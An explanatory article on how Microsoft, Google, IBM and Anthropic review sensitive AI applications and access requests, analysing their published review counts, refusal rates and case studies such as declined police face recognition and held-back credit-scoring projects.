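# Transparency reports by AI companies on reviews of sensitive applications

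## What do AI companies review, and what is a report on those reviews?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) companies examine certain products, customer projects and requests for access before allowing them. A sensitive-use review is a company's internal examination of an AI product or customer project that could seriously affect people's safety, rights or life chances. A restricted-access application is a request by a customer or researcher to use a model or service that the company does not open to everyone. A few companies publish figures or examples from these decisions, often in a transparency report, which is a periodic document about an organisation's own decisions and practices. Companies mostly decide for themselves what to include, and they do not all count the same things.

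### One request, from submission to withdrawal of access

Suppose a police force asks a technology company for face recognition software for its officers' body cameras. The software would compare passers-by with a watchlist and alert the officer to a match. A wrong match could lead to the arrest of an innocent person. Microsoft has turned down a similar request from a police department in California. Companies organise their reviews differently, but Microsoft's policy paper *Governing AI* (2023) describes a procedure in enough detail to show how such a request would be reviewed.

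An employee submits the police force's request to the reviewers, typically the salesperson or engineer who handles it. Microsoft requires its staff to report any project whose foreseeable use or misuse could cause serious injury, affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, or restrict human rights. If the employee does not recognise the project as sensitive, no case is opened and the project is not counted in any later figures.

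Next, staff in the reviewing office screen the submission by sorting it and checking whether an existing rule settles it. In its report under the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a scheme for voluntary disclosures about AI governance, Microsoft separates restricted uses, to which specific restrictions apply, from sensitive uses, which staff must report to its Office of Responsible AI. It also lists unsupported uses, for which it did not design or evaluate the system.

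A fixed rule can keep a request from ever becoming a case. Microsoft has prohibited the use of its Azure face recognition services by or for US police departments since June 2020, and it requires every customer who sets up the service to agree to that term. The contract would bar a US police department that wanted the service today, so its request might never become a case. Once a company turns a repeated refusal into a rule, its count of declined cases can therefore fall even though it serves no more police departments than before.

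If no rule settles the request, specialists examine it. At Microsoft, they read the project team's impact assessment and product documentation, question the team and consult colleagues with relevant expertise. Projects with an especially high impact or no precedent go to a panel of staff from engineering, research, human rights, policy, legal and customer-facing departments. For the body cameras, reviewers would presumably ask how often the software makes mistakes with moving faces in poor light, whether an officer must confirm a match before acting on it, and what law governs the watchlist.

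A review can approve some uses of a technology and reject others, or attach conditions to its approval. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a page of online training, describes a law enforcement agency that wanted to use face recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. The reviewers decided on each use separately. They would not support the use at traffic stops, which they considered premature given the state of the technology, and the agency dropped the idea after Microsoft explained the problems. They allowed a proof of concept in the prisons on the condition that humans kept appropriate control, the agency and Microsoft exchanged feedback, and the agency trained its staff and came back to Microsoft before deploying the system more widely.

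Someone then has to check that the customer keeps to the conditions. Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard requires its teams to compare their systems with the definitions of sensitive and restricted uses at least once a year. That check should catch a system whose use has become sensitive, but not necessarily a customer that has broken a condition, such as a prison that has stopped training its guards.

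If the company finds a breach, it can narrow or end the customer's access. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives security professionals wider use of them through its *Cyber Verification Program*. It reserves the right to narrow or end that access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Such a case may still be counted as an approval in the company's record of outcomes unless the company amends the entry.

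### Who starts a decision, who makes it and who hears of it

Different people start sensitive-use reviews, restricted-access applications and bans of existing accounts, and the three differ greatly in number. They are easy to lump together as refusals because each can leave somebody unable to use an AI system.

An employee starts a sensitive-use review and the company's reviewing office decides the outcome, with senior executives taking the hardest cases. A refused customer may get an explanation, as the law enforcement agency did. But many reviews concern the company's own products, where there is no customer to refuse. Microsoft reviewed Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that sends emails and manages calendars for office workers, because of the actions it can take on a user's behalf. If the reviewers had stopped it, perhaps only the employees building it would have known. Microsoft's account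 of the police case also doesn't include any step for telling the drivers or prisoners whose faces the system would have searched.

A restricted-access review begins when a customer applies. Microsoft runs a Limited Access scheme for face recognition, synthetic voices and some other services. The customer fills in a form, picks a use from a fixed list and gets a reply by email, normally within five to ten business days. Only customers who work directly with a Microsoft account team are eligible. Microsoft also denies forms sent from a personal email address, so a count of denied applications would include those rejected for clerical reasons as well as those judged dangerous.

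Anthropic's programme is open to organisations and individuals, but individuals can apply only for the lowest of its three tiers. Anthropic makes the decisions, and it reviews applications for the highest tier with the US government. It emails the applicant a decision or a request for more information, and an unsuccessful applicant can reapply after seven days. Because applicants can reapply, any later figures depend on whether applications or applicants are counted. An organisation that is refused twice and then approved adds two refusals and one approval to a count of applications, but appears as one successful organisation in a count of applicants.

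The company initiates a ban after the customer already has an account. Anthropic bans accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, sign-ups from unsupported locations and breaches of its terms of service. Banned users can still log in and will find an appeal form there. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* page, whereas Microsoft has a few hundred sensitive-use cases a year.

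Sensitive-use reviews can also lead to another kind of decision. Microsoft's reviewers examined Custom Neural Voice several times during its development. The service produces a synthetic voice nearly identical to a real speaker's. Among other safeguards, the reviewers chose to limit access and require customers to apply for it. A few sensitive-use reviews thus led to a stream of applications for access, which the count of sensitive-use reviews does not include.

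### How cases end, and what the published figures count

An outcome is the way a case ended. Companies use their own words for outcomes, or none, so comparing them requires fixed definitions:

- **Approved:** the project may go ahead as submitted.
- **Approved with conditions:** the project may go ahead if the team or the customer meets stated requirements, such as human confirmation of every face match.
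- **Changed:** the team alters the project itself before the company lets it proceed. The police force might give up live scanning and search only recorded images from a particular crime.
- **Withdrawn:** the customer or project team gives up before the company decides.
- **Declined:** the company refuses. An open-ended postponement belongs here too, because the customer leaves without the service.

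Real cases do not always fit neatly into these categories. Google, in an early account of its reviews, wrote that it had "decided to hold off" on offering a general-purpose face recognition service until it had worked through technology and policy questions. Under the definitions above, that case is declined, at least until Google decides again. The traffic-stop proposal is harder to classify. It counts as declined because Microsoft's reviewers had already decided against it, but a company that recorded only the customer's last step would list it as withdrawn.

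Such choices affect the refusal rate, which is the number of declined cases divided by all cases decided in the same period. If a company decides 100 cases and declines 10, its refusal rate is 10 per cent. If five of those ten customers had instead withdrawn after a quiet warning from their account manager, the company would have declined 5 of 95 decided cases, or about 5.3 per cent, even though the same ten projects would not have gone ahead. The rate also depends on the unit of counting. The law enforcement request produces one refusal in three decisions if each purpose is counted separately, but none if it is counted as a single request with a reduced scope.

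The denominator in such a fraction is the total against which a count is measured, and to use it readers need to know which stage of the review it comes from. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* gives a total of more than 1,900 submissions since 2019. For the year to June 2026 it gives more than 450, which Microsoft describes in one passage as cases submitted and in others as cases reviewed. Both can be correct if every submission is reviewed. If screening removes some, there should be fewer reviews than submissions. Microsoft does not explain which is the case.

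| Company | Published figure | Stage it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Sensitive-use submissions | Submission | How many cases went to expert review, and how they ended |
| Google | Reviews in the first six months of its programme | Expert review | How many projects Google changed or held back |
| Anthropic | Banned accounts | Action against existing accounts | How many separate people or organisations held them |
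| Anthropic | Appeals, and appeals that succeeded | Reconsideration after a ban | How many wrongly banned users never appealed |

The overturn rate is the share of appeals that end with the original decision reversed. It covers only users who appealed, and they may well differ from those who did not.

### Where the reviews and the reports came from

The reviews began several years before the annual reports. At Microsoft, the researcher Eric Horvitz and the company's president, Brad Smith, founded an internal advisory committee called Aether in 2016. According to *Aether Committee*, a history on Horvitz's website, a working group proposed the criteria for sensitive uses in 2017. The review programme started under the committee in 2018 and moved to the new Office of Responsible AI in 2019. Microsoft's published totals start in July 2019, so they appear to leave out the first reviews. Google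 announced its AI Principles in 2018 and within six months had set up a formal review of new projects, products and deals.

Promises of regular reporting followed in 2023, with some involvement from the White House. Its *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists voluntary commitments that several leading companies accepted in July of that year. The sixth commits them to publish reports on significant new models, covering safety tests, limitations and effects on society. It applies only to models more powerful than the best then available, and it does not mention customer projects or applications for access. A company could therefore honour it in full without disclosing any review decisions.

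In *Governing AI* (May 2023), written partly in response to a White House call for commitments, Microsoft promised to publish an annual AI transparency report. It repeated the promise that July in *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023), which announced that the company would accept all the White House commitments and add several more. The detailed list from Microsoft (2023) commits the company to publishing information on its "policies, systems, progress, and performance", including an account of how its governance systems work and some case studies. In *Providing further transparency on our responsible AI efforts*, the foreword to the first report in 2024, Smith and Crampton accurately described the annual report as a step that "reached beyond" the White House commitments. Microsoft never promised to publish how many projects it declines, so leaving that number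 out of a report does not break its commitment.

The term "transparency report" covers several kinds of document. The White House document uses it for reports on the testing of new models, and Microsoft uses it for an account of its whole governance programme. Anthropic's first periodic report contained figures on banned accounts, appeals, child-safety reports and government requests for data.

### Three tests for a published figure

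The first test is whether the company has published the figure at all. A company that says only that it has "declined opportunities" discloses that it has turned some down, but not how many.

To interpret a disclosed figure, readers need to know the period it covers, the stage of review, the unit of counting and the denominator. For example, a company that reports "twelve projects declined" may have decided 20 cases or 2,000. Twelve out of 20 would suggest a stricter company than twelve out of 2,000, but the comparison would also depend on how risky the projects were to begin with.

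The last test is whether an outsider can check the figure. Someone independent of the company would have to compare it with the case log, the internal record of each review, its outcome and its reasons. Even if the figure matched the log, both could omit cases that should have been reviewed and counted. For example, a body-camera project that a salesperson never reported would be missing from both.

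## What has Microsoft disclosed about its sensitive-use reviews?

Microsoft has described its sensitive-use reviews in a May 2023 policy paper and in the three annual transparency reports it has published since. It explains which projects its staff must report, gives running totals of cases and describes seven products or projects that went through review. It does not say in any of these four documents how many projects it has turned down.

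### Which projects staff must report

Employees must report an AI project if its foreseeable use or misuse meets any one of three criteria. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) includes an example of each:

- The system could seriously affect a person's legal status or opportunities in life. Microsoft's example is software that sets priorities for access to healthcare.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury. The example is a safety alert system in an industrial workplace, presumably because a worker could be hurt if the alarm failed.
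- It could restrict or undermine someone's human rights, as image recognition in public spaces might if it interfered with the right to assemble.

A project with a good purpose can qualify for sensitive-use review because the criteria cover misuse as well as intended use. Health projects often meet two of the criteria, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). For example, software that detects an illness could influence whether a patient gets treatment, and a wrong result could injure the patient. The reviewers receive more cases from health and the life sciences than from any other field.

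The first criterion referred to a "user's" legal status or life opportunities in Microsoft's 2023 paper, and to an "individual's" from 2024. The difference matters when the person at risk is not the user, such as a passer-by who may be wrongly arrested because of a police officer's body camera. Employees who took the older wording literally might not have reported such a project unless it met another criterion. Microsoft does not comment on the change, which may just be tidier drafting.

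Microsoft's newest rules, which cover AI applications it takes from other companies, prohibit deployments in restricted categories and send sensitive ones to review. Microsoft expanded its list of restricted uses to prepare for February 2025, when the European Union's AI Act began to ban practices such as social scoring, the rating of people by their social behaviour. It also added screening questions to the internal tool that development teams use to document their work. Microsoft could therefore stop a prohibited project based on the answers to those questions, without opening a sensitive-use case.

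An unsupported use is one for which Microsoft did not design or evaluate the system, and it is not necessarily sensitive. If Microsoft had tested a transcription tool only in English, using it to take minutes for a Welsh-speaking chess club would be unsupported, but would be unlikely to threaten anyone's rights. Microsoft's 2026 report gives the number of sensitive uses, but not of restricted or unsupported ones.

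### How a review proceeds

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) illustrates the review process with Copilot for Security, an AI tool that helps analysts investigate and respond to cyberattacks. Early in development, the product team assessed the harm the tool might cause, with help from a Responsible AI Champion, a colleague who advises product teams on Microsoft's rules. They concluded that it might meet the criteria for a sensitive-use review and submitted it. The Sensitive Uses team, which runs the reviews within the Office of Responsible AI, confirmed that it met them.

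The reviewers and the product team then identified the product's risks. One was that analysts would come across offensive text or malicious code in the material they were investigating. Analysts may need to see such material for their work, so the team made the tool show it only when analysts asked for it. The team also improved the product's messages to discourage analysts from relying too heavily on the AI's answers. While Microsoft released the product in phases, the team dealt with new problems every week.

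The members of Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team have backgrounds in fields such as law, engineering, cybersecurity and the social sciences. The panel that advises on the hardest cases adds specialists in human rights and privacy. Both groups consist of Microsoft staff, so a project can go through the whole review without anyone outside the company taking part in the decision.

A review normally ends with a list of requirements for that project, on top of those that the Responsible AI Standard sets for every AI system. In 2023 Microsoft said that a project had to meet these requirements to move forward, and in 2025 it called the reviewers' work "hands-on counseling". Much of that work evidently consists of making projects acceptable. A low refusal rate would therefore not prove that the reviewers were lenient, because teams might have fixed the problems or dropped their worst ideas before anyone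 had to refuse them.

### The published counts

Microsoft has published a running total in 2023, 2024 and 2026. Its exact words matter because it has not always counted the same thing.

| Account | Period | Microsoft's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, May 2023, foreword | From 2019 | "completed roughly 600 sensitive use case reviews" |
| Microsoft, May 2023, main text | July 2019 to May 2023 | "processed over 600 Sensitive Use case reviews" |
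| Microsoft, May 2023, main text | July 2022 to May 2023 | "almost 150 cases" |
| Microsoft, May 2024 | From 2019, and 2023 alone | "received over 900 submissions, including 300 in 2023 alone" |
| Microsoft, 2025 | 2024 | "77% of consultations focused on generative AI" |
| Microsoft, 2026 | From 2019, and the year to June 2026 | "processed over 1,900 submissions, including 450+ from July 2025 to June 2026" |

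Microsoft's 2025 chapter on the programme gives neither the number of cases in 2024 nor a new running total, so its figure of 77 per cent could mean 77 cases out of 100 or 385 out of 500.

The statistics that accompany the totals also change from report to report, so readers can follow little besides the total over several years. Microsoft disclosed that nearly 70 per cent of cases in 2023 involved generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, and gave a figure of 77 per cent for 2024. In 2026 it dropped that measure for sensitive-use cases and gave the share that involved AI agents, the share that came from work for particular customers, and two industries within that share.

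Separately from its sensitive-use reviews, Microsoft checks generative AI products and features before release, whether or not they are sensitive. That process handled more than 1,300 cases in 2024 and nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026. A product can go through both processes, so adding their case counts together would count some products twice.

A product can go through several reviews, as Custom Neural Voice did. If each review counts as a case, the running total of 1,900 submissions covers fewer than 1,900 products and projects.

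### Estimating the missing figures

No report gives the number of cases between January 2024 and June 2025. The 2025 report covers calendar year 2024 but omits the total. The 2026 report starts its yearly figure in July 2025 because Microsoft had switched from calendar years to years running from July to June.

Subtraction fills the gap approximately. Microsoft had received about 900 submissions by the end of 2023 and about 1,900 by June 2026, and about 450 of those came in the final year:

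1,900 − 900 − 450 = 550

That is about 31 cases a month over 18 months, which is consistent with a steady rise from 25 a month in 2023 to at least 37 a month in the year to June 2026.

However, each of the three numbers is a minimum. If Microsoft would have written "over 1,000", "over 2,000" or "500+" on reaching those marks, the first total lies between 901 and 999, the second between 1,901 and 1,999, and the final year between 450 and 499. Subtracting the first total and the final year from the second total then leaves between 403 and 648 for the period in between. The published figures are therefore compatible with a monthly number that fell after 2023 before rising steeply, at the low end of that range, or one that had almost reached its latest level by 2024, at the high end.

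The date of the first total is also uncertain. The 2024 report came out in May, and Microsoft does not say when it stopped counting. If the 900 submissions ran to the end of April 2024, the 550 missing cases arrived in 14 months rather than 18, or about 39 a month. In that case, the number of cases hardly grew afterwards.

Even a definite rise in cases would not show that Microsoft had taken on riskier work. The company supported the employees who build systems for particular customers, and they submitted about 30 per cent of the cases in the year to June 2026. It also uses the programme to spot products that new laws may class as high-risk. Both practices could lead staff to report projects they would once have overlooked, which would raise the count even if the projects were no more dangerous than before.

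In Microsoft's 2026 figures, nearly 30 per cent of the cases were custom solutions, which Microsoft builds for a particular customer. This gives a rough estimate of how many cases came from customers. Nearly 21 per cent of the custom solutions were in healthcare and the life sciences, and 10 per cent were in financial services.

| Group of cases, July 2025 to June 2026 | Calculation | Estimate | Plausible range |
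|---|---|---|---|
| Custom solutions | 30% of 450 | 135 | 126 to 150 |
| Custom solutions in health and life sciences | 21% of 135 | 28 | 26 to 31 |
| Custom solutions in financial services | 10% of 135 | 14 | 12 to 16 |

The ranges assume between 450 and 499 cases in all and read "nearly 30%" as 28 to 30 per cent. The exact counts can't be worked out from the percentages. For example, 28 health cases among 134 custom solutions and 29 among 139 would both be 20.9 per cent, which fits "nearly 21%".

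If Microsoft published a refusal rate for customers, the denominator would be closer to 135 than to 450, because only some cases involve a customer. About 93 of the estimated 135 custom solutions were in neither health nor finance. Microsoft does not break these down further, but they would include any work for police forces, armies or border agencies.

### Do the totals agree with one another?

Microsoft's totals for 2023 and 2024 are slightly inconsistent. It had completed 600 reviews by May 2023, including almost 150 since July 2022. If those 150 were evenly spaced, about 68 took place in 2023, which leaves about 532 completed by the end of 2022. Adding the 300 cases from 2023 gives about 832 by the end of that year, but Microsoft reported more than 900.

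Rounding could explain the gap of about 70. If the true total in May 2023 was 670, Microsoft could accurately write "over 600", though the foreword's "roughly 600" would be an odd description. The later count's longer period may also explain some of the gap, since submissions "since 2019" could include those from the first half of that year, which the earlier total left out, or from the first months of 2024.

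The most likely explanation is perhaps that Microsoft changed what it counted. In 2023 it counted reviews it had completed or processed, and in 2024 it counted submissions it had received. Submissions would include cases still under review and any that reviewers had sent back because the project did not meet the criteria. The confirmation step in the Copilot for Security case suggests that this can happen. The gap would then be a weak indication of how many submissions had not yet become completed reviews, or never would. It is far too uncertain to use as an estimate, because it rests on rounded numbers and an assumed even pace.

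The 2025 report uses the term "consultations", which is even looser, since a team might consult the reviewers without submitting a project. Microsoft evidently uses it to mean the same as "cases", because it applies the 77 per cent figure to both. In 2026 it returned to "submissions" for the running total, so subtracting the 2024 total from the 2026 total at least compares like with like.

The 2026 report also applies the same percentage to two different totals. In its breakdown of sensitive-use cases, Microsoft writes that more than 30 per cent, or about 135 cases, involved agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps with some independence. In its summary of the year, 30 per cent is the agentic share of the nearly 2,500 generative AI releases, or about 750. Both may be true, or Microsoft may have applied the percentage to the wrong total while editing. The first figure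 is the safer one to use for the sensitive-use programme because the detailed breakdown supports it. Agentic cases and custom solutions each make up about 30 per cent of sensitive-use cases, but the two groups can overlap, since an agent built for a bank would belong to both.

Microsoft also gives different dates for the start of its sensitive-use review programme. The date is 2017 in the 2024 report, but 2018 in the main text of the 2023 paper and 2019 in its foreword. The programme probably moved to the Office of Responsible AI in 2019, which would explain the last date. The published totals start in 2019 whichever date is right.

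### What Microsoft has said about refusals

The only statement about refusals in the four accounts dates from 2023, when Microsoft wrote that it had declined to build and deploy specific AI applications after a sensitive-use review because they were not sufficiently in line with its Responsible AI Standard and principles. Its one example was a local police department in California that wanted to use real-time face recognition on body cameras and dashboard cameras during patrols. Microsoft judged this premature and turned down the deal.

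It gave two reasons for the refusal. Face recognition was technically difficult in an uncontrolled environment such as a street. The review also helped persuade Microsoft that society needed to discuss the technology and that legislators needed to pass laws about it. The police department could have done little about the second reason, since better cameras or more training for its officers would not have produced a law. The refusal therefore depended partly on the state of the law, not only on the customer or the software.

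Microsoft does not name the department, date the decision or explain how inaccurate the software would have been. If it turned the department down before July 2019, the May 2023 total does not include Microsoft's best-known refusal.

The 2023 statement refers to "opportunities" in the plural, so Microsoft had declined at least two projects by then. Two refusals in 600 reviews would be a rate of 0.3 per cent, but the true number of refusals could be 5 or 100. It can't be calculated by subtraction, as the figure for the missing 18 months was, because Microsoft has never published the approved cases separately from the rest.

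Microsoft does not mention declined projects in the chapters on the programme in its 2024, 2025 and 2026 reports. These reports thus contain less about refusals than the policy paper in which Microsoft promised to publish annual reports. Microsoft may still have declined projects without reporting them, and some refusals may have become unnecessary once it turned them into rules, as it did with face recognition for US police.

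### What the case studies add

Readers depend on the individual cases that Microsoft describes to learn what the reviewers asked for and why, because a count shows only how often something happened.

| Account | Case | Whose project | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | Face recognition on police cameras | Customer's | Declined |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Custom Neural Voice | Microsoft's | Released, with access by application only |
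| Microsoft, 2024 | Copilot for Security | Microsoft's | Released in phases |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Copilot Voice | Microsoft's | Released |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Smart Impression | Microsoft's | Released after two previews |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Copilot Cowork | Microsoft's | Released, first to a limited group |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Copilot Health | Microsoft's | Released to selected adults in the United States |

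Smart Impression is the most informative of them. It drafts the "impression" in a radiologist's report, the part that summarises the important findings and recommends what to do next. The main danger was that the software would write something the findings did not support. It might mention an abnormality the radiologist had not reported, or leave out where in the body an abnormality was. Practising radiologists helped evaluate each version for such errors.

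To meet the reviewers' requirements, the product team set the feature to stay off until a radiologist asks for a draft. A radiologist must also review and sign off on the draft before it can enter the patient's record. In a count of outcomes, this would appear as one case approved with conditions.

Microsoft also reported that more than 100 radiologists tried the software in a private preview covering 40,000 reports. By the end of the public preview that followed, it said, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three-quarters with no more than minor edits.

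The acceptance rate does not show how accurate the drafts were, however, because a tired radiologist might approve a draft that contains a mistake. Microsoft notes that its reviews of health projects often involve looking for ways to stop users from relying too much on the software. The case study does not report how many accepted drafts were wrong, which would show better than the acceptance rate whether the sign-off requirement worked.

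Copilot Voice lets people talk to Microsoft's Copilot assistant and hear it answer. The reviewers helped organise its testing as well as judge the results. They coordinated teams inside and outside Microsoft that tried to make the system misbehave, with and without its safeguards. They also helped decide which risks to measure later, such as the system imitating a real person's voice or a user persuading it to break its rules.

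The product team dealt with the first of these risks by comparing the system's voice with the voices users can choose. If they differ too much, the system blocks the audio. The case study explains how this safeguard works but gives no measure of its effectiveness, such as the number of imitations that got through in testing. It also does not specify how many the reviewers would have tolerated.

Conditions can also have exceptions that a count would not show. Copilot Cowork, the agent that sends emails and manages calendars, must ask for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. A user who begins with "reply to everyone who wrote to me today" may therefore not see the replies before they are sent. Microsoft adds that tests of the agent showed "a higher degree of resistance" to attacks and other risks, but it does not say what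 the agent was compared with.

It is often hard to tell what the review itself changed. Microsoft links the safeguards in Smart Impression to requirements from the reviewers, but its account of Copilot Health, which answers medical questions and can draw on a user's health records, mostly describes the product team's own work. The team had members of the public and more than 250 clinicians evaluate the product, and it designed the software to ask follow-up questions when a user leaves out important details. The team may have taken these measures because the reviewers required them, or it might have taken them anyway.

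Six of the seven cases ended in a release, and so did all five in the annual reports. These figures cannot be used to estimate the approval rate, because Microsoft chose the cases. It does not explain its choice, but the structure of the reports favours products that it released. The case studies generally follow a product as its developers identify, measure and reduce risks and then release it, a stage that a stopped project would not reach. Microsoft can also discuss a product freely once it is on the market, whereas describing an abandoned one might reveal its plans to competitors.

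The published cases may still reflect how reviews usually end. If most reviews end in a list of requirements, most cases are probably approvals with conditions, and a representative sample would contain few refusals. If the latest year's share is typical, about two in every seven cases in that sample would be custom solutions. But only one of the seven published cases is a customer's project, the one for the California police, which Microsoft was able to describe without naming the customer.

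## What have Google, IBM and other developers disclosed?

Google has published vaguer counts of its reviews than Microsoft, and none since 2023, but it has described more of the work it turned down. Between 2018 and 2022 it named several products, models and kinds of customer project that it had held back, usually with reasons. Executives disclosed other refusals, including one by IBM, to Reuters in 2021.

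### How Google reviewed projects

Google's AI Principles of 2018 set out seven aims, such as benefiting society and avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of application that Google would not pursue. A one-page outline, Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, has four steps:

1. Any team can ask for a review. Reviewers also look through planned products and research papers.
2. The reviewers weigh the possible benefits and harms, using earlier decisions as precedents, and consult specialists in fields such as privacy and security.
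3. They recommend tests and safeguards, and the project team makes changes.
4. They decide whether Google should pursue the project. If the decision could affect several products, a council of senior executives makes it.

The reviewers also searched planned customer deals for risky projects, according to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020). They could therefore find cases that no employee had reported, which should have made the record more complete.

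Google Cloud, the division that sells computing and AI services to other organisations, had two review bodies of its own by then, one for products in development and one for custom deals. Google could therefore refuse to build a product for general sale, refuse to build something similar for one customer, or both.

### What Google counted

In December 2018 Google reported more than 100 reviews in the programme's first six months. Most of the projects fitted the principles. Google changed some others. In research on lip-reading software, for example, it spelled out the benefits for disabled people and the model's limits. It held back a "small number" of uses. These groups roughly correspond to approved, changed and declined cases, and Google has not published a clearer breakdown of review outcomes since. If the small number was no more than 10, the refusal rate was at most 10 per cent.

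Google's figures then became less precise. It reported "hundreds" of reviewed projects in 2019 and 2020, gave no total in 2021, and reported "hundreds" of reviews in 2022. In its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), Google wrote that it had more than doubled its reviews that year, to more than 500.

The 2023 figure helps narrow down the 2022 one. Assuming Google would have written "more than 600" if it had reached that number, it carried out between 501 and 599 reviews in 2023 and fewer than 300 in 2022. "Hundreds" would then have meant between 200 and 299. The programme started at just over 200 reviews a year, so the annual number may have changed little between 2018 and 2022.

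Generative AI probably accounts for much of the jump in 2023, when Google was adding it to many of its products and reviewed every project that involved it.

A count of reviews can include the same project more than once. For example, LaMDA, a model designed for conversation, had been through eleven separate reviews by the time Google published its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022).

Google also wrote in the 2022 update that most reviews end in approval for launch if the team applies the reviewers' suggestions. This statement appears in a paragraph about consultations with Google's product fairness testers, so it may not describe the main reviews. Elsewhere in the update, Google lists approval, approval with recommendations and "more holistic rework" as possible results. It does not list refusal, although it wrote in 2020 that its executives could stop a project.

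The table covers what Google wrote about its reviews in each account.

| Published | Number of reviews | Work named as held back | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | More than 100 in six months | General-purpose face recognition service | Unsettled technology and policy questions |
| 2019 | "Hundreds" in a year | Code for imitating voices | Risk of deception |
| 2020 | "Hundreds" since the 2019 report | Voice models, and a model that detects faked images | Risk of misuse |
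| 2021 | None | Credit-scoring product and many custom credit projects | Risk of unfair bias |
| 2022 | "Hundreds" in the year | Imagen, an image generator | Stereotypes and other harmful content |
| 2023 | More than 500 in the year | None | None |
| February 2025 | None | None | None |
| February 2026 | None | None | None |

Google thus stopped naming specific refusals a year before it stopped reporting the number of reviews. Only the 2021 row lists refused customer deals, and Google did not give a number there.

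### What Google held back, and for how long

Several of Google's refusals covered one form of a technology but left another open. For example, Google Cloud's product reviewers proposed not to offer a general-purpose face recognition service, and the executive council agreed but advised them to work on narrower products. One result was Celebrity Recognition, which helps media companies find famous people in their film and television archives.

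Before releasing its celebrity recognition tool, Google commissioned a human rights assessment from Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit. The assessors warned that customers might use the tool for surveillance. Google therefore limited it to vetted media companies, barred them from adding people to the list of celebrities, and let celebrities opt out.

Google also let its researchers publish a paper on synthetic speech but did not plan to release the code or models. The paper described an efficient way to adapt a speech system to new voices, which could help people who had lost the ability to speak but could also help impostors. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) explains why the company allowed publication. The method needed high-quality recordings, so arbitrary clips from the internet would not work, and listeners could still tell the imitation from the real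 voice.

A year later the executives made this a company-wide policy. Google allowed synthetic speech in its products if users consented and the device had privacy and security measures. It did not allow teams to release the models for anyone to use, because of the risk of deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people).

Google's reviewers at first barred even its own staff from generating pictures of people with Imagen, which makes images from written descriptions. The researchers then tested 20,000 synthetic faces and found that existing software could pick out the photorealistic ones, so Google relaxed the ban to allow images of people without photorealistic faces. In 2022, it still decided not to release Imagen to the public. Its preliminary tests had found that the model tended to draw people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes when it depicted occupations.

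By the end of 2023, Google was offering some Cloud customers Imagen with a digital watermark. Readers would count Imagen as declined if they read only the 2022 account and as approved if they read only the 2023 one.

### What executives told Reuters in 2021

In September 2021 Reuters published an account of decisions at Google, Microsoft and IBM, based on interviews with their executives responsible for AI ethics. Euronews carried a shortened version, *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), and NDTV carried a fuller one.

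In the most detailed case, a financial company asked Google Cloud in September 2020 to help it use AI to decide who should get loans. The project looked commercially attractive because Google Cloud already had large banks as customers and expected credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year.

A committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, known inside Google as Lemonaid, discussed the proposal for weeks and voted unanimously against it in October. The software would have learned from past lending decisions, so it could have repeated any discrimination in them against people of colour or other marginalised groups. The committee also told staff to turn down all other deals related to creditworthiness until Google could resolve such concerns.

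According to NDTV's text, Lemonaid had already rejected three similar proposals in the previous year, including one from a credit card company and one from a business lender. That makes at least four refused credit projects in about a year. This is the closest available figure to a count of customers Google has refused, but nobody has published how many deals the committee considered, so a refusal rate can't be calculated.

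Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) later disclosed the refusal. It says that the company's Cloud reviewers decided against a Google creditworthiness product in 2019 and confirmed that decision in mid-2020. During 2020 they also considered multiple custom projects for customers and chose not to pursue "many of these". Google then paused all such custom work, and the pause was still in force in late 2021. The report does not mention the financial company's request or the unanimous vote, and it does not give the number of projects declined.

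The two accounts also differ on who decides. Reuters described a committee of about 20 people, but Google wrote that its deal committee had four senior members who all had to agree. Google may have reorganised the committee after October 2020, or the other participants may have advised but had no formal vote.

Like Microsoft's rule on face recognition for US police, the pause could have lowered later counts of refusals, because sales staff no longer had much reason to submit credit-scoring deals.

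Google's executives also told Reuters about software that infers emotions from faces. In 2020 the company's executive council held back new services of this kind, partly because people in different cultures associate facial expressions with different feelings. A Google Cloud committee then reviewed an existing service that sorted photographs by joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. It blocked 13 more emotions that Google had planned to add, including embarrassment and contentment. The committee was considering replacing the service with one that would describe a frown or a smile without interpreting it.

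In its 2021 report, Google wrote only that reviews of "affective technologies", which detect or respond to emotions, had increased. It did not mention that some of these reviews had ended in the refusals described in the interviews.

Microsoft disclosed its review of Custom Neural Voice, a service that imitates a real speaker. Its reviewers debated the service for more than two years and consulted the company's president before allowing its full release in February 2021. They weighed its use for people with impaired speech against the danger of fake recordings of politicians. As conditions of the approval, Microsoft had to verify that the speaker consented, and staff trained in its policies had to approve each purchase. Microsoft described the approval again in its 2023 policy paper.

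Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, IBM's AI Ethics Board, made up of about 20 department heads, refused a client's request to adapt face recognition technology to detect fevers and face coverings. Christina Montgomery, who co-chaired the board, told Reuters that checks by people would be enough and would intrude less on privacy, because nobody would keep the photographs for an AI database. IBM later announced that it was discontinuing its face recognition service.

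In the lending case, Google objected that the technology might be unfair, and thought better research might solve the problem. IBM's board instead compared the technology it reviewed with a simpler way of doing the same job and found it unnecessary, an objection that more accurate software would not have resolved.

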